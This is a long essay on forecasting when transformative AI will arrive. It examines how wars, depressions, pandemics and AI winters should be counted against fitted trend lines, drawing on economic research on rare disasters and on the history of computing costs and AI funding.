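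Sanders replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent to him, and that he and his co-author had tried to estimate each assuming the others didn't happen. He also doubted that grouping them would help much, because a forecaster would still have to look up how often wars and pandemics happen to estimate the total.

A century contains too few disasters of this size to settle whether they are independent, but the influenza of 1918 is evidence that they aren't, since it spread among troops in the last year of the First World War. Still, dependence could change the forecast only slightly. In the extreme case, every pandemic or depression that derails AI would coincide with a war that also derails it. The three factors would then multiply to 70% instead of 60%, and the final forecast would be 0.47%.

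A more serious group of objections concerns conditional probability. The essay's probability for each step is supposed to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and one of those is a massive expansion in chip production. One critic argued that with so many new factories, Taiwan would matter much less, so a war there would do less damage. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the essay's odds might be too closely tied to where factories are today.

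Another critic similarly thought that a severe depression would be much less likely than the essay's historical rate implies, because machines might already do a fifth of today's work in a world on its way to transformative AI. Sanders agreed that a world with cheap and capable AI would be hard to predict from precedent, but he expected AI to speed up the economy roughly in line with earlier improvements in software, with no sudden jump until late in the period. An AI boom could also end in a crash, as rapid growth built on borrowed money has before.

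One critic also questioned the order of events, asking how there could be time for a war to derail anything if the technical steps succeed only just before 2043. Sanders answered that the derailments come before transformative AI and prevent it from arriving on time. The critic accepted this but noted that parts of the essay assume advanced AI already exists, such as its discussion of AI-designed pandemics. A pandemic of that kind can happen only in the last part of the period, so it shouldn't be assigned 20 full years of risk.

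The last objection is that a war might speed up AI development. Governments at war spend heavily on technology that could help them win, and a threat to Taiwan could push other countries to build chip factories. One critic guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had a 20% chance of making transformative AI by 2043 more likely. The chance would be higher if the war began by 2030 and close to zero if it began in 2041, too late to help. Even if this guess is right, a war over Taiwan would be much more likely to delay transformative AI than to speed it up.

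The critic who wanted the essay to count lucky accelerations as well as setbacks showed how much they could raise the forecast. Suppose an international race, an investment boom and a scientific breakthrough each have a 5% chance of bringing transformative AI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the date. The chance that at least one does so is about 14%, which raises the final forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance for each, the forecast would still be around 3%. Sanders said it was very reasonable to include such events and agreed that they lead to much higher numbers.

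The 5% figures are probably too generous. If the technical steps are as hard as the essay assumes, most worlds that miss 2043 miss it by decades, as the critic admitted, and an investment boom would have to make up all that time. The example still shows how fragile a very low forecast is. When the chance of failure is 99%, a small chance of rescue outweighs any reasonable discount for disaster. The two are closer in size when the forecast is near 50%. A 40% discount lowers a 50% forecast to 30%, and a 14% chance of rescue raises it to 37%.

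### What has happened to the technical assumptions

The essay's lowest technical probability, 16%, was for AI that could match a human worker for less than $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it on a comparison with the brain, which they thought might do the equivalent of 10²⁰ FLOP or more per second. Sanders said this estimate could be 10 to 100 times too high. Correcting for that would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16% and raise the final forecast to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

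Critics thought the whole comparison was unsound. One noted in 2023 that GPT-4 already wrote text for much less than a human writer would charge. Another tested the comparison against self-driving cars. If driving takes about a tenth of the brain's capacity, a car would need 10¹⁶ FLOP a second even on a brain estimate a thousand times lower than the essay's, but the self-driving systems of the time used closer to 10¹⁴. Sanders had cited the slow progress of these cars as a reason to expect AI to learn physical tasks slowly. Driverless taxis have since started carrying paying passengers in several American cities.

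The cost of running a model at a given level of ability has also fallen steeply since 2023, and AI systems can now complete tasks so long that METR has trouble measuring them. For computer work, the essay's odds on cost now look much too low.

Its full definition is harder to meet because it covers nearly all valuable work, including physical jobs that need cheap, capable robots. Some office work is also proving difficult. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers both the explosive growth in AI companies' revenue and the trouble AI still has running a business. Sanders had given the chief executive's job as an example of something AI might be slow to learn.

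The derailment factors remove more percentage points when the technical forecast is higher. A 40% discount lowers a forecast of 1.1% by less than half a percentage point, but it would lower a forecast of 50% by 20 points. If the technical forecast has risen because people expect AI sooner, though, the discount should shrink, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise for anyone who expects transformative AI within 5 or 10 years. If the risk in their three interruption factors is spread evenly across the 20 years, the discount is about 23% for a ten-year period and 12% for a five-year one.

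Some forecasts are now shorter still. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Over two years, the same factors give a discount of about 5%, much less than the ordinary uncertainty in such a forecast. But an automated coder would fall well short of AI that can do nearly all valuable work, and a war that cut off the chip supply could delay that more capable AI even if it came too late to delay the automated coder.

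## What a fitted trend line does and does not include

A simple model shows how much the window matters. In the model, AI progress runs at a steady rate, with random interruptions on average once in every 20 years of progress. Each interruption stops progress for three years, after which it resumes from where it stopped, at the same rate as before. Real interruptions are more complicated, in some ways that matter, but this model is enough to quantify double counting.

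### Counting the same interruptions once and twice

In the model, 20 years of progress take 23 calendar years on average. A line fitted to several centuries of such a record would climb at 20/23 of the undisturbed rate, or 87%. If AI needs ten undisturbed years of progress to reach some threshold, the line gives

10 × 23/20 = 11.5 years

The extra year and a half is the average delay from interruptions. There is an average of half an interruption for every ten years of progress, and each interruption adds three years.

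Now suppose the forecaster reads some history, learns that interruptions take up three years in every 23, and stretches the forecast to allow for them:

11.5 × 23/20 = 13.2 years

The correct average is still 11.5 years, so the extra 1.7 years come from counting interruptions twice. The error grows with the distance to the threshold. If the threshold is 30 undisturbed years away, the correct average is 34.5 years and the doubly discounted one is almost 40.

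### When the window is calm

Nobody has centuries of AI data. Take a window of 15 years instead, with progress under way when it opens. If interruptions arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). For one interruption every 20 years, that is

e^(−15/20) ≈ 47%

Almost half of all such 15-year windows contain no interruption. A trend line fitted to one of these windows rises at the full undisturbed rate and reaches the threshold in ten years. A forecaster is right to extend this to 11.5 years, because the line does not account for interruptions. For a once-a-century event, the chance that a 15-year window contains no interruption is 86%.

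A short window can also include too much interruption. If one three-year interruption falls within the 15 years, progress has run for only 12 of them, and its average rate is 80% of the undisturbed rate. A gap that would take ten years to close without interruptions then seems to need 12.5 years. But the long-run average is about two-thirds of an interruption per 15 years, which no actual window can contain, so this estimate is a year too long and the forecaster should predict an earlier date.

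How much does a calm window reveal about the true rate? The usual test is to find the rate at which 15 clean years would be a 5% fluke:

e^(−15λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/15 = 20% a year

At 95% confidence, 15 calm years rule out only interruptions that come more often than about once every five years. The record is too short to distinguish one every ten years from one every thousand. The highest annual rate compatible with the record is approximately three divided by the number of calm years, so ruling out anything more frequent than once a century would take 300 of them. At the limit of 20% a year, progress would run for five of every eight years, and the ten-year gap would take 16 years. The calm record alone is therefore compatible with any answer from 10 to 16 years.

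A forecaster can do better by adding the calm years to a longer record. Suppose an earlier 100 years of progress suffered five interruptions. Adding 15 calm years, with no interruptions, lowers the rate from one interruption every 20 years to one every 23, and the average time to the threshold falls from 11.5 years to 11.3. This assumes that the risk of interruption has stayed the same. Someone who thinks the world has become safer, perhaps because central banks have learned to stop banking panics, may reduce the discount further, but their knowledge of central banks is what justifies that reduction.

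### The peso problem

The name "peso problem" comes from the currency markets of the 1970s. Mexico had kept its currency fixed at 12.5 pesos to the dollar since 1954, yet peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits, and traders priced pesos for delivery months later below the official rate. While the peso held its value, the traders appeared to be repeating the same mistake. In August 1976 Mexico gave up the fixed rate, and within weeks the peso had lost more than a third of its value.

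The traders had been allowing for a devaluation all along. If they put its chance at 10% a year and expected a fall of 40%, four extra percentage points of interest a year were fair compensation. An economist with data up to July 1976 would have found nothing in the data to explain the extra interest. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) notes that markets can "look flawed, even if they are not" when prices allow for extreme possibilities.

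That economist at least had a clue, since the odd interest rates suggested that people with money at stake feared something absent from the data. A record of training compute has no such clue because it shows what developers built, and their worries about a war affect it only if they build less as a result. AI forecasters whose data cover a calm period therefore have to look for the missing events in other periods, other countries or other technologies.

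In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) tried to explain why shares had returned about seven percentage points a year more than government bills, far more than the economy's ordinary ups and downs seemed to justify. He argued that investors also feared disasters on the scale of the Great Depression. One country has too few of these to show how often they happen, so he searched the twentieth-century records of 35 countries for falls of at least 15% in output per person. He found 60, with an average fall of 29%. This implies a 1.7% chance of such a fall per country per year.

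The 3,500 country-years from 35 countries are weaker evidence than they might seem, because disasters spread from one country to another. The two world wars and the Great Depression account for 47 of the 60 falls. Barro notes that counting only global shocks gives three in a century. That may be the more relevant count for AI, which depends on a worldwide supply chain, and three events give only a rough estimate of the rate.

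Barro's model also shows how far a calm sample overstates growth. The excess is the yearly chance of a disaster multiplied by its average size:

1.7% × 29% ≈ 0.5 percentage points a year

An economy that grows by 2.5% a year in calm times grows by 2.0% a year on average once disasters are included. Barro mentions the peso problem and considers this effect on averages only moderate. That may be fair for share prices, but a forecaster would expect the economy to double in 28 years at 2.5% growth and in 35 years at 2.0%. This delay is proportionally longer than the one in the 20-year model.

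Barro adds, citing earlier work on stock returns, that the samples with available data tend to be those without disasters. AI forecasters may introduce a similar bias when they start the window where the trend begins to look straight. A straight stretch is less likely to contain an interruption, so the formula, which assumes a window picked at random, probably understates the chance that a forecaster's window contains none.

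### Why the date of a loss matters

Even when an interruption does fall within the window, the fitted line may include much more or less of it than it should. Most forecasters fit lines by least squares, which means choosing the line that makes the squared distances to the data points as small as possible. Let the window run from time 0 to time 1, with evenly spaced measurements *y* on a logarithmic scale. The least-squares slope is then

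slope = 12 × average of (*t* − ½) × *y*

Points near either end of the window have the most influence on the slope, and points near the middle have hardly any. Now suppose an interruption at time *x* causes a lasting loss of size *L*, so that every later point is lower by *L*. The slope changes by

−12 × *L* × ∫ₓ¹ (*t* − ½) d*t* = −6*x*(1 − *x*) × *L*

The loss lowers average growth across the window by *L*, but it lowers the slope of the fitted line by 6*x*(1 − *x*) times *L*, where *x* is the fraction of the window that comes before the loss. A loss in the middle of the window therefore lowers the slope by 1.5 times *L*, a loss a tenth of the way from either end lowers it by about half of *L*, and a loss at the very edge doesn't change it. Losses near the edges have little effect on the slope because an early loss lowers nearly all the points together, which shifts the whole line down,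 and a late loss lowers too few points to tilt the line much.

The table below shows what happens to the three-year interruption in a 15-year window. The second column gives the share averaged over those three years.

| When progress stops | Share of the loss included | Fitted rate, compared with undisturbed | Forecast for a ten-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 0.52 | 90% | 11.2 years |
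| Years 4–6 | 1.24 | 75% | 13.3 years |
| Years 7–9 | 1.48 | 70% | 14.2 years |
| Years 10–12 | 1.24 | 75% | 13.3 years |
| Years 13–15 | 0.52 | 90% | 11.2 years |

The same interruption can add 1.2 years or 4.2 years to the forecast, depending only on its date. The share averages exactly one across all possible dates, so a very long record with many interruptions gives the right allowance. With only one or two interruptions, the allowance depends on when they happened to occur.

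Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, avoid this problem by subtracting the first measurement from the last and dividing by the number of years to estimate average growth. In the example, that gives 12 years of progress in 15 and a forecast of 12.5 years, regardless of when the stop occurred. The drawback is that the estimate depends on only two data points, so an error in either directly affects the growth rate.

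Developers have released more and more AI models each year, so the data are not evenly spaced and the formula is only a guide. It still shows why the same event can count quite differently in lines fitted over different periods. If the data were evenly spaced up to late 2026, a lasting loss in March 2020 would count about 1.4 times in a line fitted from 2010, but only about 0.8 times in one fitted from 2019.

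An interruption late in the window also leaves the fitted line above the latest measurement. If progress stopped for the last three years, the gap is almost two years of progress. A forecaster who reads off where the line crosses the threshold gets 9.0 years, which is sooner than with no interruption at all. This method assumes that progress will jump back to the line. Starting from the latest measurement with the same slope gives 11.2 years and assumes that the lost progress is never recovered.

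### Losses that last and losses that people make up

Statisticians have a model for each assumption. In one, the trend is a fixed line. Events push the data off it for a while, and the data return. The other is a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *μ* is average growth and *n*ₜ is the year's random shock. Nothing pulls the data back to an old path, so shocks accumulate.

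In *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, Stock and Watson (1988) call forecasts that extend a fixed trend line "simple, intuitively appealing, and wrong". They extended one line fitted to US output in the 1950s and another fitted to the 1960s, as forecasters in 1960 and 1970 might have done. By 1987 the two lines were far from each other and from actual output, and their error bands had failed too.

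Much of the evidence for accumulating shocks goes back to a 1982 article by Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser, who tested 14 yearly economic series, including output, wages and prices, with records of 60 to 100 years. Stock and Watson report that the test did not reject the accumulating model for any series except unemployment. But that may only mean the test is weak. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, re-examined the same evidence and found that the tests could not tell the two models apart, even though the models describe the economy very differently. *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again* gives more reason to think that long spans of data can settle the question, and argues that it matters because the two models give very different long-run forecasts. Since even a century of economic data leaves room for argument, 15 years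 of AI data won't show which model is right for AI.

A forecast depends heavily on whether lost progress is later made up. Suppose that after each three-year stop, progress runs at double speed for three years and returns to its old path. A line fitted to a long record then has the same slope as it would without interruptions. A threshold arrives late only if it falls during an interruption or the catch-up period afterwards. The delay averages about four months across all possible thresholds and is never more than three years. The average does not grow for more distant thresholds, whereas lasting losses add a year and a half of delay for every ten years of progress. If people make up what they lose, a forecaster should not adjust the slope, whether or not the fitted period included interruptions.

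A recovery can also mislead when the data window starts partway through it. In Barro's figures, Japanese output per person grew by 4.3% a year from 1954 to 2004, but by only 2.7% a year from 1890 to 2004. Output per person fell by half between 1943 and 1945. A window that starts in 1954 leaves out that fall and probably includes part of the rebound, so growth looks faster than it would in calm years alone or over a period that includes the disaster.

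In *Growth Dynamics*, Cerra and Saxena (2008) compared a large set of rich and poor countries and found that output lost in financial crises mostly does not come back, while output partly recovers after civil wars. In *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, they (2018) extended the finding to recessions of every type, using data from 1974 to 2012. They also restated their earlier estimates of the lasting loss, which were 5% of output after a balance-of-payments crisis (when a country runs short of foreign money), 10% after a banking crisis and 15% when both happen together.

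Other economists have challenged parts of this. In a comment also titled *Growth Dynamics*, Mueller (2012) argues that Cerra and Saxena coded civil wars incorrectly. Correcting the coding raises the estimated loss from the average civil war to 18% of output, more than for any other crisis they studied. Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, show that standard estimates of how long a loss lasts are highly sensitive to the choice of statistical model. Barro and Ursúa (2012), in their survey *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, report that richer models of disasters now allow for recovery afterwards, which Barro's 2006 model did not. The evidence leans towards lasting losses after financial crises, but it is too unsettled to support an exact figure.

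Applying these percentages to AI also requires converting them into time lost. A lasting loss of 10% sets back an economy that grows by 2.5% a year by about four years, but it sets back a quantity that grows fivefold a year by less than a month. To delay AI by years, an interruption would have to hold back growth for years or destroy something slow to rebuild, such as chip factories. Cerra and Saxena's results are useful for judging whether lost progress comes back, but much less useful for judging how much progress an interruption would take away.

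### The average and the range

Even a line with exactly the right slope gives only an average. In the original model, with ten undisturbed years to go, the possible outcomes are these:

| Interruptions before the threshold | Chance | Time to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 10 years |
| One | 30% | 13 years |
| Two | 8% | 16 years |
| Three or more | 1% | 19 years or longer |

The average is 11.5 years, which is not one of the possible outcomes. The threshold is reached in ten years more often than not, so ten years is the median, the earliest point by which the odds of reaching it are at least even. Many AI forecasts state a median. In this example, accounting for interruptions adds a year and a half to the average but does not change the median.

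The average is an even poorer guide when events are rarer and more severe. Suppose a disaster strikes once a century and stops progress for ten years. Over ten years of progress, it adds an average of one year, but there is a 90% chance of no delay and a 10% chance of at least ten years' delay. A forecaster could correctly include that one year in the slope but base the range on how the data scatter in ordinary times. The published range might then be 9 to 14 years, which would miss the one outcome in ten where the disaster strikes.

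Barro's data show how a calm period can give the right average growth rate but far too narrow a range. US output per person grew by 2.1% a year both from 1890 to 2004 and in the calmer years from 1954. But the standard deviation, which measures how much growth varies from year to year, was 4.5 percentage points over the long period and 2.2 over the short one. Across the seven large economies he compares, the standard deviation averaged 6.1 points over the long period and 2.3 over the short one. The calm years fit a normal distribution, or bell curve, quite well, but the full record has far too many extreme years to fit one. Poor early statistics explain some of the extra variation, as Barro says, though wars and depressions explain most of it.

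Farmer and Lafond measured how wide the range around a technology forecast should be. They collected the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, hard disks, solar panels and many chemicals. For each technology, they chose a past year as a starting point, calculated the average change in cost over the previous five years, and extended it up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this for every possible starting year, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

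If shocks accumulate as in a random walk, the squared error of a forecast should grow roughly in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks along the way, which no amount of past data can remove. The second comes from having the growth rate slightly wrong, a mistake that builds up every year. For a forecast ten years ahead based on 15 years of changes, the sum is 16.7. Its square root is about four, so the typical error is four times the size of one year's random shock. With only five years of data, it is five and a half times.

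The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to good and bad years tending to come in runs. They also found that faster-improving technologies were more erratic, with yearly shocks around three-quarters as large as the yearly improvement. On those figures, a ten-year forecast from a 15-year window has a typical error of about three years of progress, or four once the runs are included. That is more than twice the year and a half that interruptions add to the average in the model. The range can be wide even for a technology that is improving quickly. Solar panel prices had been falling by about 10% a year, but Farmer and Lafond still forecast a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

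This is fairly good evidence for trusting trend lines. The 53 records include sudden changes of trend, each with its own causes, and Farmer and Lafond conclude that these were too small or too rare to ruin the forecasts. They found no significant bias in either direction in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. In longer forecasts, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, as it would be if the short windows had left out some interruptions. However, they had much less data for those forecasts.

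Most of Farmer and Lafond's records are short, often only 15 or 20 years, so few can contain a world war or a depression. The two found little sign that extreme shocks were more common than a normal distribution implies. Barro would have found the same if he had looked only at the years after 1954. Farmer and Lafond's error ranges are a sound guide to the ordinary setbacks technologies face, but they are subject to the peso problem like any others.

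Replacing calendar time with another measure doesn't help much either. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its total past production doubles, so expected progress slows when factories close and production drops. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on Wright's law with forecasts based on time and found that, in the vast majority of cases, they missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

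### The discount that remains

A forecaster who wants to avoid both errors should discount only for the expected interruptions that exceed those already in the window, and then widen the range. Let *w* be the share of the window's potential progress that interruptions took away for good, and *f* the share the forecaster expects them to take in future. The corrected average is

trend forecast × (1 − *w*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

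In the model, *f* is 3/23, or 13%. Over a very long record, *w* is also 13%, so a trend forecast of 11.5 years needs no change. If the window had no stops, *w* is zero, and a forecast of ten years becomes 11.5. If a 15-year window included one three-year stop, *w* is 20%, and a forecast of 12.5 years becomes 11.5. This last case uses the simple average of growth. For a least-squares line, *w* must be multiplied by the share in the earlier table. Losses that people later make up count as zero in both *w* and *f*.

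The comparison works best for one kind of event at a time, since a window that contains a pandemic may still contain no great war. The hard part is estimating *f*, which requires both a base rate for the event and an estimate of how long it would delay AI. The delay is usually much less certain than the base rate.

To widen the range, a forecaster has to go back to the separate outcomes and their probabilities. Interruptions within the fitted period matter here too, because the slope includes only their average effect, and the next decade may have none or three.

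The forecaster should calculate the probability of reaching a threshold by a given date directly from the separate outcomes. If the threshold is ten undisturbed years away and the deadline is in 12 years, the model gives a 61% chance of meeting the deadline, since a single interruption is enough to miss it. That figure already includes the whole discount for interruptions. Moving the expected date from 10 years to 11.5 and then multiplying the chance of success by 61% would subtract the same interruptions twice, even though the fitted window contained none.

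## What wars, depressions and AI winters did to computing and AI before 2010

A trend fitted to data starting in 1950 or earlier covers wars, recessions and two AI winters, but the long record gives little evidence of how much they slowed progress. The Second World War sped up computing. The data on the Great Depression are too coarse to show an effect, and computers kept getting cheaper through both AI winters because most demand for them came from outside AI.

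### Computing costs since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. His data cover much of the same history as Kurzweil's chart, but others can check them.

Nordhaus measured computing speed against a person working by hand. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has a computing power of one. He rated machines built before about 1944 by how long they took to add. For later machines he used formulas that also count memory and multiplication, and then standard sets of programs. He joined the results into one index. Because errors could build up across the linked tests, he had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a recent PC. The PC was 470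 billion times as fast as a person by this direct comparison and 410 billion times as fast by the index. He calculated costs by combining each machine's price with the expense of running it and correcting for inflation.

Computing became about seven trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of the fall came after 1945. Nordhaus fitted a line whose slope could change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The table converts his rates into halving times for the cost of computing.

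| Period | Halving time | Main interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Over a century | Two world wars, Great Depression |
| 1945–1955 | 18 months | Korean War, one or more US recessions |
| 1955–1965 | 20 months | Two US recessions |
| 1965–1975 | 23 months | Two US recessions, start of the first AI winter |
| 1975–1985 | 39 months | Two US recessions, rest of the first AI winter |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months | One US recession, second AI winter |
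| 1995–2006 | 14 months | One US recession |

The first row counts against the idea that computing advanced smoothly through the Depression, because there was little progress for a depression to interrupt. Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold gain from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. He estimates that costs fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, with a margin of error that includes no fall at all.

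His data also could not show an interruption if there was one. He found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the figures reasonably reliable for only 12, and he grouped everything from 1900 to 1939 together when he compared periods. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. If calculators were improving by 3% a year, roughly his figure for the time, a complete halt throughout the 1930s would have left them about a quarter less capable than they would otherwise have been, a gap too small to detect in these data.

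The later rows don't show slower progress in troubled decades either, except possibly between 1975 and 1985. If costs had kept falling after 1975 at the previous decade's rate, computing in 1985 would have cost less than a quarter of what it did. That shortfall equals about four years of progress. Nordhaus could not determine exactly when the slowdown happened or what caused it. Part of it may come from a change in the machines he counted, since his typical computer of the 1980s had half the memory of his typical computer of the 1970s, probably because the sample had begun to include small personal computers. Still, an unexplained loss of four years is large enough to weaken the claim that recessions never affected the trend.

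Nordhaus also observed that the rapid gains of the last three decades in his data came from a fairly stable industry in "the world's most stable country". This suggests a peso problem, where a sample leaves out a rare event that could still happen. Even his long record contains little evidence of what happens to computing when the main producing country is in serious trouble.

### The war that sped computing up

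Nordhaus's statistical test dates the big change in the pace of computing progress to 1944, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well. The US Army had commissioned ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, in 1943 for its Ballistics Research Laboratory. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the US military paid directly or indirectly for most computing projects of the 1940s and 1950s. During the 1950s, IBM received more money for custom military systems, such as the hardware for an air defence network, than for its new standard computers.

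The sharpest change in the whole record is an acceleration that began during a world war. The war may not have caused all of it, because engineers were already building computers with relays and vacuum tubes when it started or soon after. American laboratories also benefited from being out of reach of enemy bombers. In Germany, the engineer Konrad Zuse lost his Z3, a programmable relay computer, in an air raid on Berlin in 1943. A war in which both sides attacked chip factories might cause similar losses across the whole industry.

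A trend line fitted across the 1940s therefore includes no slowdown from war and, if anything, includes a wartime speedup. In the formula for the corrected average, *w*, the share of progress lost to war within the window, would be negative. A forecaster who expects the next major war to slow AI down can subtract the full expected loss without double counting, and should arguably remove the wartime speedup from the trend as well.

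### Patents in the Depression

U.S. patent applications fell 37% during the Depression, from 89,752 in 1929 to 56,558 in 1933, according to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008). In 1938, the best year of a weak recovery, they were still about a quarter below their 1929 level. They first fell more than 40% below that level in 1941 and reached their lowest point, 45,493, in 1943. They did not pass the 1929 figure until 1965.

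Inventors filed about 231,000 fewer patent applications in the 1930s than they would have at the 1929 rate, or more than two and a half years' worth. If computing inventions fell by the same proportion, and every missing application meant lost progress, the delay would be serious.

Both assumptions are doubtful. The figures cover inventions of every kind, and patent applications were lowest in the year the Army ordered ENIAC. In the 1950s, the cost of computing halved about every year and a half while applications stayed well below their 1929 level. The count can also fall because inventors can't afford the fees or keep military work secret. It is good evidence that a depression disrupts invention in general, but weak evidence of how much it would delay any one technology.

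The delay between an application and a patent can also hide a shock. The patent office granted 45,267 patents in 1929 and 53,458 in 1932, presumably because examiners were still working through applications from before the crash. Someone counting only granted patents would have concluded that invention boomed in the worst years of the Depression. AI model releases may respond to a shock with a similar lag, since developers plan models and pay for much of the hardware well before release.

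### A first AI winter that may not have happened

Online summaries such as Wikipedia's article *AI winter* give the usual dates for the AI winters, 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. The story of the first begins with a report that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned from the mathematician James Lighthill because it wanted grounds for withdrawing money from the country's leading AI laboratory, in Edinburgh. In the report, published in 1973, Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on the brain, but opposed funding ambitious attempts to join the two in a science of machine intelligence. British support for AI then collapsed.

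In 1973, the US Congress barred the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, originally ARPA) from funding research that did not directly serve military needs. The agency had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. It now wanted its funding to have a clearer military purpose and attached more conditions to it.

Haigh doubts that these cuts amounted to a winter for the whole field. He cites the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists, which had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. It grew about 23% a year through what should have been the worst of the winter, much faster than the society as a whole. A 1977 conference of AI researchers drew nearly 1,000 people. Haigh thinks the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members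 later wrote most of the field's memoirs.

SIGART membership measures interest in AI better than it measures research. A student who joined for the newsletter did nothing to make up for a laboratory's lost grant, and the laboratories that lost money had done most of the leading work. But if Haigh is even roughly right, the interruption in the 1970s was smaller than its dates suggest, and a forecaster who assumes that a trend through that decade includes six lost years would overestimate how much interruption the trend already reflects.

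### The collapse of expert systems

The second AI winter, which nobody disputes, followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules supplied by specialists to tasks such as diagnosing blood infections. The computer maker DEC used one to check customers' orders and said that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes a rush of investment, including heavy spending by governments in Japan, Britain, Europe and the United States. One founder recalled that a new expert-system company seemed to form every week. MIT alone produced two companies that sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, AI researchers' favourite programming language.

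The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. Customers had also found that expert systems, which were meant to replace human experts, needed specialists to maintain them. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, more than most companies could afford. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned the self-driving land vehicle intended as the showpiece of its Strategic Computing programme, and in 1988 the programme cancelled new spending on AI.

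The effects on research lasted longer than the usual dates imply. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply to a low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for graduate students and young researchers. Haigh calls the slump a two-decade winter, which would cover about a third of the years between 1952 and 2010, compared with about a ninth under the usual dates.

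He found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. The record may also differ outside the English-speaking world. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Why cheaper computers can hide an AI winter

In Nordhaus's table, computing costs fell fastest in the decade 1985–1995, even though the expert-systems industry collapsed in those years.

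Banks, airlines, armies and eventually households bought computers for reasons unconnected with AI, and their money paid for better chips. If AI had vanished altogether in 1987, the price of a processor would not have changed much. Haigh notes that even in the 1950s and 1960s, spending on AI looked quite small beside military investment in computing generally.

Cheaper hardware helped cause the AI winter. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the crash in expert systems to their need for specialised machines, which could not compete with ordinary desktop computers. When DARPA lost faith in AI, it moved its computing research towards high-performance computing. Some of the money that AI researchers lost may therefore have gone into hardware whose progress would later look unbroken to a forecaster.

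The steady trend in computing costs shows that the AI winters did not disrupt the computer industry, but it does not show that AI itself withstood them. A forecast that only extends this trend therefore makes no allowance for another AI winter, however far back the data go.

Training compute before 2010 has this problem too. It measures what AI developers used, but it behaved much like a measure of computer prices. Nordhaus's rates imply that the cost of computing halved about 37 times between 1952 and 2006. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* gives a central estimate of 21 months for training compute to double, which implies about 30 doublings over the same years, or between 22 and 38 allowing for error. Cheaper computing is enough to explain all of that growth without any increase in budgets. A researcher who trained one network a year on whatever machine the department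 owned could have kept up with the trend through both AI winters.

After 2010, training compute grew much faster than chips improved, and bigger budgets made up the difference. A collapse in AI funding would now quickly slow the growth of training compute, but the trend since 2010 doesn't include an AI winter.

### Nineteen systems in 58 years

There are too few data points to show whether the winters reduced training compute. The pre-2010 trend in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* is based on 19 systems. The paper doesn't list them, but its references suggest that only one dates from 1974–1980, a Japanese pattern-recognition network called the Neocognitron, and four from 1987–1993: networks that learned to pronounce English, steer a vehicle, read handwritten zip codes and play backgammon.

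Even if the second winter had stopped growth completely for seven years, the loss would be hard to detect from the 19 systems. At a doubling every 20 months, training compute would have ended up 18 times lower than otherwise, a loss of about 1.3 orders of magnitude. But the systems are widely scattered, typically about one and a half orders of magnitude above or below the fitted line if they are spread evenly over the period. With so few points and so much scatter, an estimate of the loss would have a standard error (its typical error from chance alone) of about 1.3 orders of magnitude, as large as the loss itself. Statisticians usually want an effect to be at least twice its standard error before they treat it as real.

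A smaller cut would be practically impossible to detect. Halving the budget for a typical training run would hurt researchers badly, but the paper's estimates for individual systems are expected to be accurate only to within a factor of about two.

A larger table from Epoch AI is of limited help. It gives training compute for two systems from 1974–1980 and 16 from 1987–1993. It has no estimates between November 1966 and September 1975, so it can't show how fast compute was growing just before the first winter. The estimates for 1992 alone range from 5 × 10⁷ FLOP for a network used to study cancer drugs to 2 × 10¹³ for the backgammon program, a difference of more than five orders of magnitude.

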